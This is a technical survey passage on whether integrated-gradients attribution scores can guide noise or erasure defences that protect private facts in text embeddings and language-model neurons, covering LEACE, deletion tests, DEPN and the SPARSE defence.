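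Experiments on images also raise the worry that attribution scores may be a poor guide even to which features a network uses. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and stamped a translucent watermark on some of the pictures. In one version of the training data, the watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help predict the animal. Networks trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

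Across these two groups of networks, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 70% of the variation in how much importance IG assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2%. When Clark and colleagues inverted the colour coding, so that brighter pixels had smaller values, the watermark's share of the scores fell instead of rising. A likely reason is that IG multiplies the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so large values tend to get large scores. The study didn't cover embeddings, but a dimension whose values are always large could be given noise for the same reason.

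### Rotating the axes

Suppose the attack model computes F(e) = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/2. This measures how far the embedding extends along the direction u = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, so the whole secret lies along u. At the embedding (1, 1, 1, 1), F is 2. With a zero baseline, each dimension changes by 1 and each partial derivative is 0.5, so IG gives each dimension a score of 0.5. Noise scaled in proportion to these scores is therefore isotropic.

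Rotating the axes so that the first one points along u changes the embedding's coordinates to (2, 0, 0, 0). F is then the first coordinate, and the IG scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0. The text, the attack and the distances between embeddings stay the same, but noise allocated by these scores now all goes to the coordinate that holds the secret.

Putting all the noise along u protects the secret much better than spreading the same total variance evenly. Suppose F is +2 when the secret is true and −2 when it is false, and the noise variances across the four directions sum to 4. Isotropic noise has a variance of 1 along u, and the attacker is right 98% of the time. Putting all the noise along u lowers that to 84% and leaves any useful content in the other three directions intact. Isotropic noise would need four times the total variance to lower the attacker's accuracy as much.

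In the original coordinates, noise along u adds one random number with variance 1 to all four dimensions. Each dimension gets as much noise as it does under isotropic noise, but the noise is perfectly correlated across dimensions. The noise covariance Σ has ones on the diagonal in both cases, while its other entries are 0 for isotropic noise and 1 for noise along u. A defence that only chooses a noise level for each dimension sets the diagonal and leaves the other entries at zero, so it can't produce the better noise, however good its attribution scores are.

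The redundancy example has the same structure. Its two copies of the secret lie along the single direction (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, and the last row of the table covers noise added along that direction.

Per-dimension noise makes sense only if sensitive facts tend to line up with single coordinates. Similarity search gives no reason to expect this. Rotating every embedding in the same way preserves all lengths, distances and cosine similarities, so a training objective based on cosine similarity has the same value whichever axes are used. Some parts of a network, such as normalisation layers that rescale each coordinate, treat coordinates separately, and this may give the axes some meaning. How much meaning they gain probably varies from model to model.

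In a pilot test by Tsai and colleagues, deleting sensitive words changed some embedding dimensions far more than others, but this doesn't settle whether individual dimensions are meaningful. If deleting a word moved the embedding along a single random direction in 768 dimensions, the tenth of coordinates that changed most would still change about thirty times as much as the tenth that changed least. The pilot recorded each dimension's largest change over many sentences, which should narrow the gap if different words move embeddings in different random directions, so its result may be some evidence for meaningful axes. Applying the same random rotation to all the embeddings and repeating the test would check this directly. If the contrast is just as strong, the original axes are no more meaningful than random ones.

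Researchers who edit concepts inside language models often start with directions. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, a 2026 paper on erasing knowledge from language models, factorises token embeddings into combinations of shared directions, then looks for the directions that belong to a concept.

IG's scores change under rotation because IG multiplies the average gradient along the path by the embedding one coordinate at a time, and the result depends on the axes. The average gradient itself points along u whichever axes one uses. A defender could therefore skip the multiplication and add noise along the average gradient, and some defences do shape noise by direction using the Jacobian, the matrix of a function's derivatives. Shaping noise this way deals with rotation but not with redundancy, since the gradient of F(e) = e₁ has no component along dimension 2.

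### The impossibility theorems

The redundancy and rotation examples use attack models so simple that IG describes their behaviour correctly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that IG can describe the behaviour of more flexible models incorrectly.

Interpreting an attribution score can be framed as a hypothesis test. An analyst uses a feature's score to decide between two claims about the model near the input, for example that raising the feature raises the output or that it lowers it. The test's sensitivity is the chance of accepting the first claim when it is true, and its specificity is the chance of rejecting it when it is false. With random guessing, the two add up to 1. No test based on scores from a complete and linear attribution method, such as IG or SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values), can guarantee a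 higher sum.

The proof needs two assumptions:

- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either kind of behaviour near the input with a freely chosen shape elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the two claims are about.

A dimension's IG score can be changed to any value without changing how the model behaves near the embedding. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that if a function depends on only one dimension, then by completeness and dummy, that dimension's score equals the function's total change from baseline to input. Suppose an attack model F gives dimension 1 a score of 0.1, and we add to it a function g(e₁) that is 0 at the baseline, rises to 5 before e₁ reaches its value in the embedding, and then stays at 5. Dimension 1 has a score of 5 under g,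 so by linearity its score under F + g is 5.1. Near the embedding, the two models differ only by a constant, so small changes to the embedding affect both in the same way. Other choices of g can give dimension 1 any other score.

A score of zero is no more reliable, because a dimension can score zero even where the output is sensitive to it. The function F(e) = e₁(1 − e₁) is 0 at both e₁ = 0 and e₁ = 1, so dimension 1 scores zero at e₁ = 1 when the baseline is zero. The slope there is −1, so even a little noise on that dimension would change the output.

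The second assumption usually holds for a noise defence, because noise mild enough to keep search usable moves a coordinate by much less than its typical distance from a zero baseline. The defender cares about the model's behaviour within that small range, but the scores also depend on its behaviour between that range and the baseline.

The theorem limits what one can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Later papers sometimes misstate it. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but IG has both.

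### Simpler models and direct queries

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a rich class of models contains misleading ones, but not that training will produce one. However, IG also came close to random guessing in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, so the problem doesn't seem confined to contrived functions.

One solution is to use a simpler attack model. If F is linear, dividing a dimension's IG score by its distance from the baseline recovers its weight exactly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend this to models that are nearly linear. They show that the scores from any method satisfying completeness, dummy and linearity equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that shrinks as the model's curvature decreases. Their bound on the remainder also grows with the number of dimensions, so with 768 dimensions the curvature has to be very small for the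 bound to be useful.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail to represent even some very simple functions that contain a single correlation. It has a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features, which suggests that a defender might do better to score sets of dimensions together.

Another option is to query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know about the model, then evaluating it repeatedly to find out. A defender who wants to know how much noise on dimension i lowers the attack's confidence can add the noise and measure the drop. Testing a hundred noisy copies for each of 768 dimensions takes 76,800 evaluations per text. This requires little compute for a small classifier but a lot for Vec2Text, which corrects its output repeatedly.

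Neither way around the impossibility theorem makes attribution scores show where information is encoded, rather than which dimensions a model uses. The theorem does not apply to the attack models in the redundancy and rotation examples because both are linear, yet the problem remains. Querying the model in the redundancy example would confirm that noise on dimension 2 does not affect it, but this would not help against a retrained attacker.

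### Removing a concept as a subspace

Concept erasure methods start from the data rather than from one attack model. They look for every direction that a linear classifier could use to predict a concept, such as a patient's sex, the language of a document or the presence of a disease, and remove the subspace those directions span.

Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), the method that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, works as follows:

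1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the embeddings.
2. Project the embeddings onto the space at right angles to the classifier's weights, so that this classifier can no longer tell them apart.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier beats the majority guess.

In the redundancy example, if the first classifier used dimension 1, the classifier retrained after its removal could use the copy in dimension 2. A per-dimension score from a single model involves no such retraining. INLP needed about 18 rounds to remove phrase-start information from BERT's representations, although the property has only two values.

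The 18 rounds exaggerate how redundantly BERT stores phrase boundaries. A classifier's weights needn't point along the direction in which the concept varies, so each round may remove only part of the concept, together with some unrelated content. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) measured this unintended damage in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Removing grammatical dependency labels from BERT took 779 projections with INLP and 41 with the newer method LEACE. INLP cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 9%, but the same number of random projections cut it to 5%, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of dependency labels in particular. LEACE cut accuracy to 87%, while random projections left it at 94%. The same caution applies to the BERT results in general, because such experiments assume that a probe can decode the property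 and that the removal takes out that property and little else (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the smallest change to the embeddings that removes all covariance with the concept. If X is the embedding and C the concept label, it chooses the matrix P that

minimises E‖PX − X‖² subject to Cov(PX, C) = 0.

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, give the solution as

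P = I − W⁺(WΣ_XC)(WΣ_XC)⁺W.

Here Σ_XC contains the covariance of each dimension with the concept, the matrix W rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in all directions, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. Read from right to left, the formula rescales the space, picks out the part that varies with the concept, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. A constant shift then restores the average embedding.

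In the rotation example, if the content at right angles to u is uncorrelated with the secret, LEACE subtracts the mean of the four coordinates from each of them. The embedding (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), and (3, 1, 2, −2) becomes (2, 0, 1, −3). All four coordinates change in both embeddings, although LEACE removes only one direction. In the redundancy example, LEACE removes both copies by removing one direction. In the suppressor example, it turns (s + n, n) into (n, n), which removes the secret from dimension 1 but keeps the unrelated content that setting the dimension to zero would also have removed.

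After LEACE, no linear classifier can predict the concept with lower loss than a predictor that ignores the embedding. This holds exactly when the covariance between the embedding and the concept is zero. The guarantee includes linear classifiers that the adversary trains later, whereas IG scores from one attack model provide no such guarantee.

### Erasure on text embeddings

Fan and colleagues tested LEACE on ten text-embedding models to improve search rather than privacy. They wanted to match documents by content, regardless of source or language. With paired summaries of Swiss court cases in German and French, the first principal component, the direction along which the embeddings varied most, separated the two languages almost exactly. After erasing language, the share of German and Italian summaries whose counterpart came first in the search results rose from 18% to 83% with E5-large.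 Erasers trained on one collection didn't reduce search quality on others. A concept can evidently occupy a small subspace of a real text embedding, and removing that subspace can leave the rest largely intact.

Private words are harder to erase than language. The gains were largest when one direction accounted for much of the variation between embeddings (the correlation was 0.79), and a single diagnosis is unlikely to account for much. LEACE also needs labelled examples of the concept. Search didn't improve when Fan and colleagues tried to erase the source of news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles each, and patients' names would be rarer still. Erasing each independent concept also removes at least one direction, so erasing 768 of them would leave nothing of a 768-dimensional embedding.

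### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE's guarantee applies to the loss that a linear classifier minimises in training, not to its accuracy, and holds only for the distribution used to fit the eraser. In the BERT experiments, a new probe trained after LEACE still identified dependency labels 14% of the time, against 11% for always guessing the most common label. Accuracy can therefore be slightly above the level of guessing even when there is "no linear information" in the guaranteed sense.

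Nonlinear attackers are the larger problem. Let s be the secret and r an independent random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let e₁ = r and e₂ = r·s. Neither dimension covaries with s, so LEACE leaves the embedding unchanged, but an attacker who multiplies the two dimensions gets r²·s = s. Real embeddings are unlikely to hide a fact this neatly, but *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can still recover concepts after linear erasure, and describes nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. Vec2Text and the other neural attacks on embeddings are nonlinear, so LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover them.

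IG can succeed in this case. If the attack model computes F(e) = e₁·e₂, each dimension gets an IG score of s/2 with a zero baseline, so a defender using these scores adds noise to both. LEACE misses the secret because it accounts only for linear relationships, while IG can locate it if the attack model has already learned to multiply the two dimensions.

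## Removal tests: what happens when high-scoring dimensions are deleted

The usual way to test whether real embeddings hold redundant copies of a private fact is a deletion test. Researchers delete the dimensions that an attribution method scores highest and measure what a model can still do without them. They have run such tests on word embeddings, sentence embeddings and, most often, the neurons inside language models.

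### Designing a deletion test

The researcher ranks the dimensions by score and makes three copies of each embedding: one without the k highest-scoring dimensions, one without the k lowest-scoring, and one without k dimensions chosen at random. Deleting a dimension usually means setting it to zero. The researcher then runs the same model on every copy and compares how much accuracy drops.

If deleting the top-scoring dimensions lowers the model's performance more than deleting random ones, the scores identify dimensions that the model uses. If deleting the lowest-scoring dimensions lowers performance less than random deletion does, a low score is a fair sign that this model can do without the dimension. The random deletions also measure redundancy, because a model that performs almost as well without a random half of its input can't have needed much of that half.

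The tests so far use one fixed model, so they show only which dimensions that model uses. To find out what the embedding still encodes after the deletion, the researcher has to train a new model on it. That result also limits how much protection noise on the deleted dimensions could provide. An attacker who knows which dimensions carry noise can ignore them, so the best attack on the noisy embedding does at least as well as the best attack on an embedding without those dimensions. If a retrained attack can still recover the diagnosis after the top 77 dimensions are deleted, no amount of noise on those 77 can hide it.

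A deletion can also look successful because it has broken the model in general. Careful tests therefore check for damage to outputs unrelated to the target.

### Deleting columns from a text classifier

Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018) ran an early removal test on embedding dimensions in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*. Their classifier, TextCNN, slides filters over runs of three, four or five word embeddings. For each document, they added up each dimension's scores over all the words, then set the highest-scoring dimensions to zero in every word's embedding.

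The comparison covers two attribution methods, saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but not IG. Saliency is the raw gradient, including its sign. LRP passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer according to how much each unit contributed, so that the scores add up to the output. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews after 150 columns are deleted.

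| Columns deleted | Positive reviews (%) | Negative reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest by LRP | 2.1 | 95.7 |
| Highest by saliency | 96.4 | 98.1 |
| Random | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| Lowest by LRP | 98.7 | 99.7 |

LRP clearly found columns that the classifier needed to recognise positive reviews, and saliency did not. Small differences in the table mean little, because a second random deletion of 150 columns left accuracy on positive reviews at 98.5%, almost six points higher than after the first.

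The 2.1% accuracy on positive reviews is less impressive than it looks, because guessing between two classes would give 50%. The deletion therefore pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer, rather than only removing information. Xiong and colleagues deleted the columns that counted most in favour of the correct class and kept those that counted against it. The classifier may also tend to answer "negative" when much of its input is zero, which would explain why accuracy on negative reviews hardly fell. The results were similarly uneven on a bank's reports about its customers, where accuracy fell to 6% for low-risk customers but only to 89% for high-risk ones. Nobody trained a new classifier on the remaining columns in either case, so those columns may still have contained the information needed to classify the texts.

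The researchers also tested 415 consumer complaints about bank accounts that the classifier had labelled correctly. After they deleted 150 columns by LRP score, the classifier still labelled 124 complaints correctly and assigned 37 to the category "credit reporting". When they instead ranked columns by the difference between their scores for the two categories, it assigned 100 to "credit reporting". Even within one network, which columns are worth deleting depends on the target function.

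When Xiong and colleagues deleted the top seven convolutional filters, one step further into the network, accuracy on Yelp fell to 60% with LRP and 63% with saliency, compared with 99% when random filters were deleted. Saliency had failed on the embedding columns but worked almost as well as LRP on the filters. A likely reason for the earlier failure is that the gradient doesn't include the size of the value it multiplies. A column with a steep gradient and a value near zero scores high, although setting it to zero changes almost nothing. IG includes the value, so it might have done better on the columns, but good results at one layer evidently don't guarantee good results at another.

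### Sentence embeddings that survive heavy deletion

Deleting dimensions at random does little harm to modern sentence embeddings. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) studied models that take a task instruction along with the text. Keeping only the first 512 of the 3,584 dimensions produced by one such model, gte-Qwen2, lowered its search quality by about 1.5 points, and keeping only 128 lowered its clustering score by about 0.8. On five classification tasks, such as sorting reviews by sentiment, eight dimensions did nearly as well as the full set. With two dimensions, the average score was 76.3, slightly higher than the 75.7 that an older model, E5-large, achieved with all 1,024 of its dimensions.

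Removing randomly chosen dimensions gave the same general pattern, so the order of the dimensions doesn't explain these results. Ordering could matter in some embedding models, because some developers train them to put the most important information first, which would make the rest easy to cut off. A related 2025 paper is titled after its main finding, *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact on Retrieval and Classification Tasks*.

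Part of the explanation is that the dot product in cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension. If no small group of terms dominates the sum, a random half of the terms gives a good estimate of the total.

These results are discouraging for a defender. The classification tests trained a fresh classifier on the remaining dimensions, so they measured what the shortened embeddings encode. Attribute inference is the same operation as search, so if a seventh of the dimensions can rank documents almost as well as all of them, they can probably rank candidate diagnoses fairly well too.

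This argument has limits. The instruction specifies which property to emphasize, so sentiment is unusually easy to read from an embedding made for sentiment classification. Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated that describing the structure of gte-Qwen2's embeddings takes about 22 dimensions with classification prompts and 38 with prompts for judging sentence similarity. Finer distinctions need more dimensions, and performance on search and similarity fell after fewer deletions than performance on classification did. Redundancy also varies between models. Cutting E5-large to 128 dimensions, an eighth of the total, lowered its clustering score by about 13 points. Identifying a patient's exact name may require finer distinctions than any of these tasks did.

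The success of so few dimensions does not support the concentration claim, that sensitive information sits in a small part of the embedding, as Fukuhata and Kano (2025) show in *Few Dimensions are Enough*. They trained BERT on eight language tasks, then at test time gave the classifier only two or three of the final vector's 768 dimensions. On film-review sentiment, the best pair reached 94.2%, compared with 94.8% for all 768. The main exception was the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the best pair scored 75% and the full vector 83%.

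The best pair came from a search, but good sets were not rare. In one run, Fukuhata and Kano drew 75 random triples out of about 75 million, and at least five of them scored 92.9% or higher on sentiment. Any given dimension has about a one-in-four chance of appearing in 75 random triples, so these five can't all have scored well because of one special dimension. The sentiment label must have been readable from many dimensions, and a defender would have to protect all of them.

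BERT is an extreme case because training had adapted the entire network to the label. With its original layers frozen, sentiment accuracy was 78% even with every dimension available. Embedding models aren't trained to identify intubated patients, so they may well encode a diagnosis less redundantly.

### Dimensions with extreme values

The polling argument fails if a few dimensions dominate the sum. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such dominance in the token vectors of four language models. They split the cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens into one contribution per dimension. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's final layer, the most extreme dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

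Deleting a dimension that dominates similarity changes which tokens count as similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, similarities computed from the other 767 explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. They also set dimensions to zero one at a time and measured how much the models' predicted words changed. The dimensions that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer. These extreme dimensions correlated strongly with token position and punctuation, which are not the information a privacy defence is meant to protect.

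Because IG scores grow with distance from the baseline, a zero baseline can put a dimension with extreme values at the top of the ranking even when its gradient is tiny. Using the average embedding as the baseline removes most of this effect. A ranking by raw change, like the one in the pilot test by Tsai and colleagues, has a related weakness, because a dimension with very large variance will change a lot no matter which word is deleted.

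Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the vectors, which means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgments of word similarity. They studied general language models, and the older word embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe had no such dominant dimensions. Models trained for sentence similarity may not have them either, but a defender should check before trusting any ranking, which takes only minutes.

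### Finding neurons that hold memorized text

The most thorough deletion tests of IG have been on neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers. These layers process each token's vector separately, and researchers often describe them as the model's memory. A neuron is one number in the layer's intermediate result, and the task is to find the neurons that let a model recite a passage from its training data.

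Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built two benchmarks for testing localization methods. For the first, they took 156 sentences defining things, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the feed-forward neurons and trained only the weights attached to them until the model memorized the sentence. They then tested whether a localization method could find those neurons.

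The second benchmark uses passages that the models had memorized on their own, 505 for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL. Each model could continue a passage almost perfectly when given its opening. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring neurons in nearly every layer, then measured how many tokens of the passage the model still got right and how much the deletion harmed its recall of all the other memorized passages.

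IG used a zero baseline. The main method compared with it was hard concrete, a learned mask that gives every neuron a switch close to either 0 or 1. It trains all the switches together to keep the passage intact with as few neurons as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The first column of results below shows the share of injected neurons that each method found when the injection used 0.1% of neurons and the method could select the same number. The other columns show the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after deleting 0.5% of neurons.

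| Model | Method | Injected neurons found (%) | Loss on target passage | Loss on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Hard concrete | 47.5 | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT2-XL | IG | 13.8 | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Hard concrete | 48.5 | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | IG | 18.0 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Hard concrete | 46.4 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | IG | 29.3 | 32.3 | 4.9 |

Random choice found 0.1% of the injected neurons, and deleting random neurons lowered the score on the target passage by at most half a point. IG scores therefore contain information about where these models store a passage. But they missed most of the injected neurons in all three models, and IG came close to the learned mask only in the small original GPT-2, with 53.5% against 56.4%. In the Pythia models, a crude score based on the size of each neuron's activation found more injected neurons than IG.

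In the last two columns, IG seems to affect other passages less, but it also erases less of the target, so a fairer comparison uses settings where both methods erase a similar amount of the target. On Pythia 6.9B, deleting 0.1% of neurons by hard concrete lowered the score on the target by 29.2 points and on other passages by 3.8. IG produced similar drops of 32.3 and 4.9, but with five times as many neurons deleted. The same comparison on Pythia 2.8B gives drops of 29.0 and 3.7 for hard concrete and 30.3 and 2.1 for IG. Hard concrete therefore needs far fewer neurons to erase a similar amount of the target, but it doesn't consistently do less damage to other passages.

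Chang and colleagues attribute the mask's advantage to choosing neurons jointly. They also ranked neurons by the damage caused by deleting each one alone, which performed about as well as IG and worse than the mask. If two neurons can each do the same job, deleting either alone has no effect, so this ranking puts both near the bottom. Penalizing the mask for every neuron it keeps makes the selection depend on which neurons the model can lose together.

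No method isolated a single passage. Deleting the neurons for one postal address also damaged other addresses, and deleting those for poems, Shakespeare or the Bible damaged the other two. The methods may be imprecise, or the models may use shared neurons for related texts, in which case perfect localization is impossible. Memory was also spread over layers. Deleting neurons from a single layer of GPT2-XL erased less of the target than spreading the same number of deletions over 47 layers, except in the lowest layer, where deletion damaged everything. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* reports a trade-off between speed and effectiveness for most of the removal strategies it reviews.

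### Privacy neurons

Some researchers have used such scores directly as a privacy defence. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, fine-tuned BERT on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron until it had memorized names and phone numbers. They then looked for "privacy neurons" responsible for the leaks and set them to zero. The score of a neuron with value β is

Att = (β/m) · Σⱼ ∂P(Y | X, jβ/m)/∂w, for j = 1, …, m,

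where P is the probability that the model completes the context X with the private text Y, w is the neuron's activation, and m is 20. For text of several tokens, they add up each token's gradient divided by its probability, which is the gradient of the log-probability.

The formula resembles IG with a zero baseline, but as written it varies one neuron while the others keep their values. Integrating the gradient along that path gives the change in output from deleting that neuron alone. The score therefore approximates the one-at-a-time deletion that did worse than learned masks in the memorization benchmarks. To protect several texts at once, Wu and colleagues deleted the neurons that were among the highest-scoring for the most texts.

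The study measured leakage of phone numbers by exposure, which is based on how high the true number ranks among all possible numbers. Each point of exposure lost doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. Deleting 200 neurons, about 0.5% of the total, lowered the average exposure of 20 numbers from 15.7 to 9.8, so an attacker would need about sixty times as many guesses. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. Training with differential privacy instead gave a lower exposure, 3.1, but a higher perplexity, 5.43. A BERT that had never seen the emails had an exposure of 1.6, so the model with deleted neurons still retained much of what it had memorized.

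The random control weakens the case for localization. Deleting 200 random neurons lowered exposure by 3.1 points, more than half of the 5.8-point drop from deleting the privacy neurons in the same comparison, and left perplexity unchanged. The method also scaled badly. For 1,000 phone numbers, Wu and colleagues deleted 2,000 neurons, and exposure fell only from 8.3 to 8.0 while perplexity rose to 3.81.

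Changing the prompt removed most of the protection. Deletion lowered exposure by 2.8 points with "Contact me at", the prompt that had preceded the numbers in training, but by only 0.5 with "My phone number is" and 0.2 with "You can call me at". Deletion seems to have blocked one route to the number and left the others open, as happens when a defender protects only the copy of a secret that one attack model uses. Wu and colleagues instead count the result as robustness, because exposure fell in every case.

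Queries in another language have a similar effect. Dong, Yang and colleagues (*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, 2025) fine-tuned three models of three to eight billion parameters on synthetic English texts containing people's jobs, emails and phone numbers. The models also revealed these details when asked in Chinese, Spanish, French, German and Japanese. DEPN cut leakage by 23% in English but by only 10 to 14% in the other languages.

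Their own method uses the same attribution formula, again with 20 steps, and adds thresholds. A neuron is active for a prompt if its score exceeds 10% of the highest score for that prompt. It is a privacy neuron if it is active for a large enough share of prompts, which the paper gives as 40% in one place and 50% in another. Privacy neurons found in all six languages are called "universal", and the rest are language-specific. The method sets both kinds to zero.

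Dong and colleagues measured leakage by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the model always ranks the correct private token first and ½ if it always ranks it second. Averaged over languages, leakage fell from about 0.6 to between 0.43 and 0.47, while perplexity rose by 4% to 12%, depending on the model. Leakage was lower than with DEPN, which left it at 0.51 to 0.53, but the models still ranked the private tokens high.

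Deleting random neurons again reduced leakage. With 2,000 neurons deleted and results averaged over the six languages, the reduction was between 35% and 56% of that from deleting privacy neurons, so the attribution scores account for only part of the effect. For Japanese questions to Qwen2.5-7B, random deletion worked better, lowering leakage from 0.607 to 0.562, compared with 0.583 for the privacy neurons.

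### Rankings, edits and later training

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) describes two ways neuron rankings can mislead. Researchers often rank neurons with a probe and then test the ranking with the same probe, so a good result may come from a good probe rather than a good ranking. A probe also finds neurons that encode a property, which may not be the ones the model uses. A noise defence can make the first mistake by scoring dimensions with one attack model and evaluating the noise against the same model. It has the reverse of the second problem, because IG scores reflect which dimensions the model uses and may miss others that encode the property.

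A successful intervention is weak evidence for a correct localization. According to Chang and colleagues, Hase and colleagues argued in 2023 that the success of an edit to a model's knowledge is uncorrelated with localization. An edit that adjusts weights by gradient descent has so much freedom that it can work in the wrong place. Chang and colleagues chose deletion for their benchmark partly because setting neurons to zero allows much less freedom. Adding noise is also a blunt intervention, but enough of it will reduce leakage whichever dimensions it is added to. A test of localization therefore needs to compare noise in high-scoring dimensions with the same amount of noise in random ones.

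Even a correct localization may become outdated if the model is trained further. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which connections inside two language models mattered for a task during fine-tuning. They estimated the causal effect of each connection at 20 points in each of ten training epochs and added up the changes. The important connections changed substantially, even for a task on which the model scored above 85% at the start. Attention components, which carry information between tokens, changed far more than feed-forward ones.

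Chen and colleagues conclude that a map of the current network can't reliably guide later updates, and that localization has seemed to work mainly because its users applied it to knowledge stored in the stable feed-forward layers. Privacy neurons sit in those layers, so this problem should affect them less. For embeddings, the nearest parallel to the changing network is the attack model. An embedding from a fixed model doesn't change, but an attack model that keeps training may come to rely on different dimensions, which would make earlier scores out of date. If the company replaces the embedding model, the defender has to recompute all the scores.

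### From neurons to embedding dimensions

Feed-forward neurons are probably easier to localize than embedding dimensions. Each neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, which gives single neurons a significance that similarity training does not give to single embedding dimensions. Embeddings also have far fewer dimensions than GPT2-XL has neurons. Chang and colleagues could delete any of 6,400 neurons in each of 47 layers of that model. Half a percent of those is about 1,500 neurons, compared with about four dimensions in a 768-dimensional embedding.

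An attacker with a stolen embedding is also in a stronger position than someone who can only send prompts to a language model, because the attacker can train any network on the embedding. Someone limited to prompts has to use the network as the developer left it, and even then, rephrasing the prompt or switching languages recovered much of what deletion had hidden. Deletion results on a fixed model are therefore closer to a best case for the defender.

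The advantage of choosing jointly is more likely to carry over, because the same reasoning applies wherever information is duplicated. The main version of SPARSE also learns a mask.

No study covered here deleted embedding dimensions by attribution score and then retrained the classifier. Xiong and colleagues deleted dimensions by score but didn't retrain, while Tsukagoshi and Sasano trained new classifiers on shortened embeddings but didn't use attribution scores. A combined experiment would involve retraining an attack without the top tenth of dimensions by IG score, and again without a random tenth. The retrained attack would probably perform nearly as well in either case, since sentence embeddings can lose most of their dimensions and still support search.

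## The direct test: integrated gradients as a guide for noise on text embeddings

The most direct test of IG as a guide for noise comes from SPARSE, a defence that Tsai and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026. Its main version learns a score for each dimension from pairs of sentences, without using IG or any attack model, and adds more noise where the score is high. A second version, SPARSE-WB, takes its scores from IG and is otherwise the same. Tsai and colleagues compared both versions with isotropic noise at the same privacy budget.

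### Learning a mask from paired sentences

The user first chooses a privacy concept, a set of words to protect, such as the names of diseases in a hospital's notes. In the experiments, software for recognising names, places and medical terms picked out the words. For each sentence that contains one of them, SPARSE makes a copy without it. "This male has known coronary disease" would become "This male has known disease". The embedding model then embeds both versions.

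The next step is to find a small set of dimensions from which a classifier can tell the two kinds of sentence apart. SPARSE multiplies dimension i of every embedding by a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, and feeds the result to a small neural network. It trains the network and the mask together to minimise

classification loss + λ × (expected number of dimensions that the mask keeps),

where λ sets how strongly the method favours small masks.

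Gradient descent can't train a mask of plain zeros and ones, because it needs values that change smoothly. SPARSE therefore uses hard concrete masks, the kind that did best in the memorization benchmarks. During training, each mask value is random. For a number μ drawn evenly from between 0 and 1,

s = σ((log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log α)/β),
m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts α and β separately for each dimension. Stretching s slightly beyond that range and then clipping it to the range allows m to be exactly 0 or 1. If α and β are both 1, then s equals μ, and m is exactly 0 in 8% of draws and exactly 1 in another 8%. Raising log α to 4 makes m exactly 1 in 83% of draws. Training on 10,000 sentences took 25 minutes on one graphics card, and each new concept needs its own mask. In *Learnable Privacy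 Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues also used learned masks, to locate the neurons with which language models memorize personal data.

The training objective rewards finding enough dimensions to detect the sensitive word, but not finding every dimension that reveals it. In the redundancy example, where dimensions 1 and 2 both equal the secret, one of them is enough for perfect classification, and keeping the other only adds to the penalty. The mask would therefore drop one copy, which would get almost no noise. A defender would do better to require that a classifier trained on the dimensions outside the mask fail.

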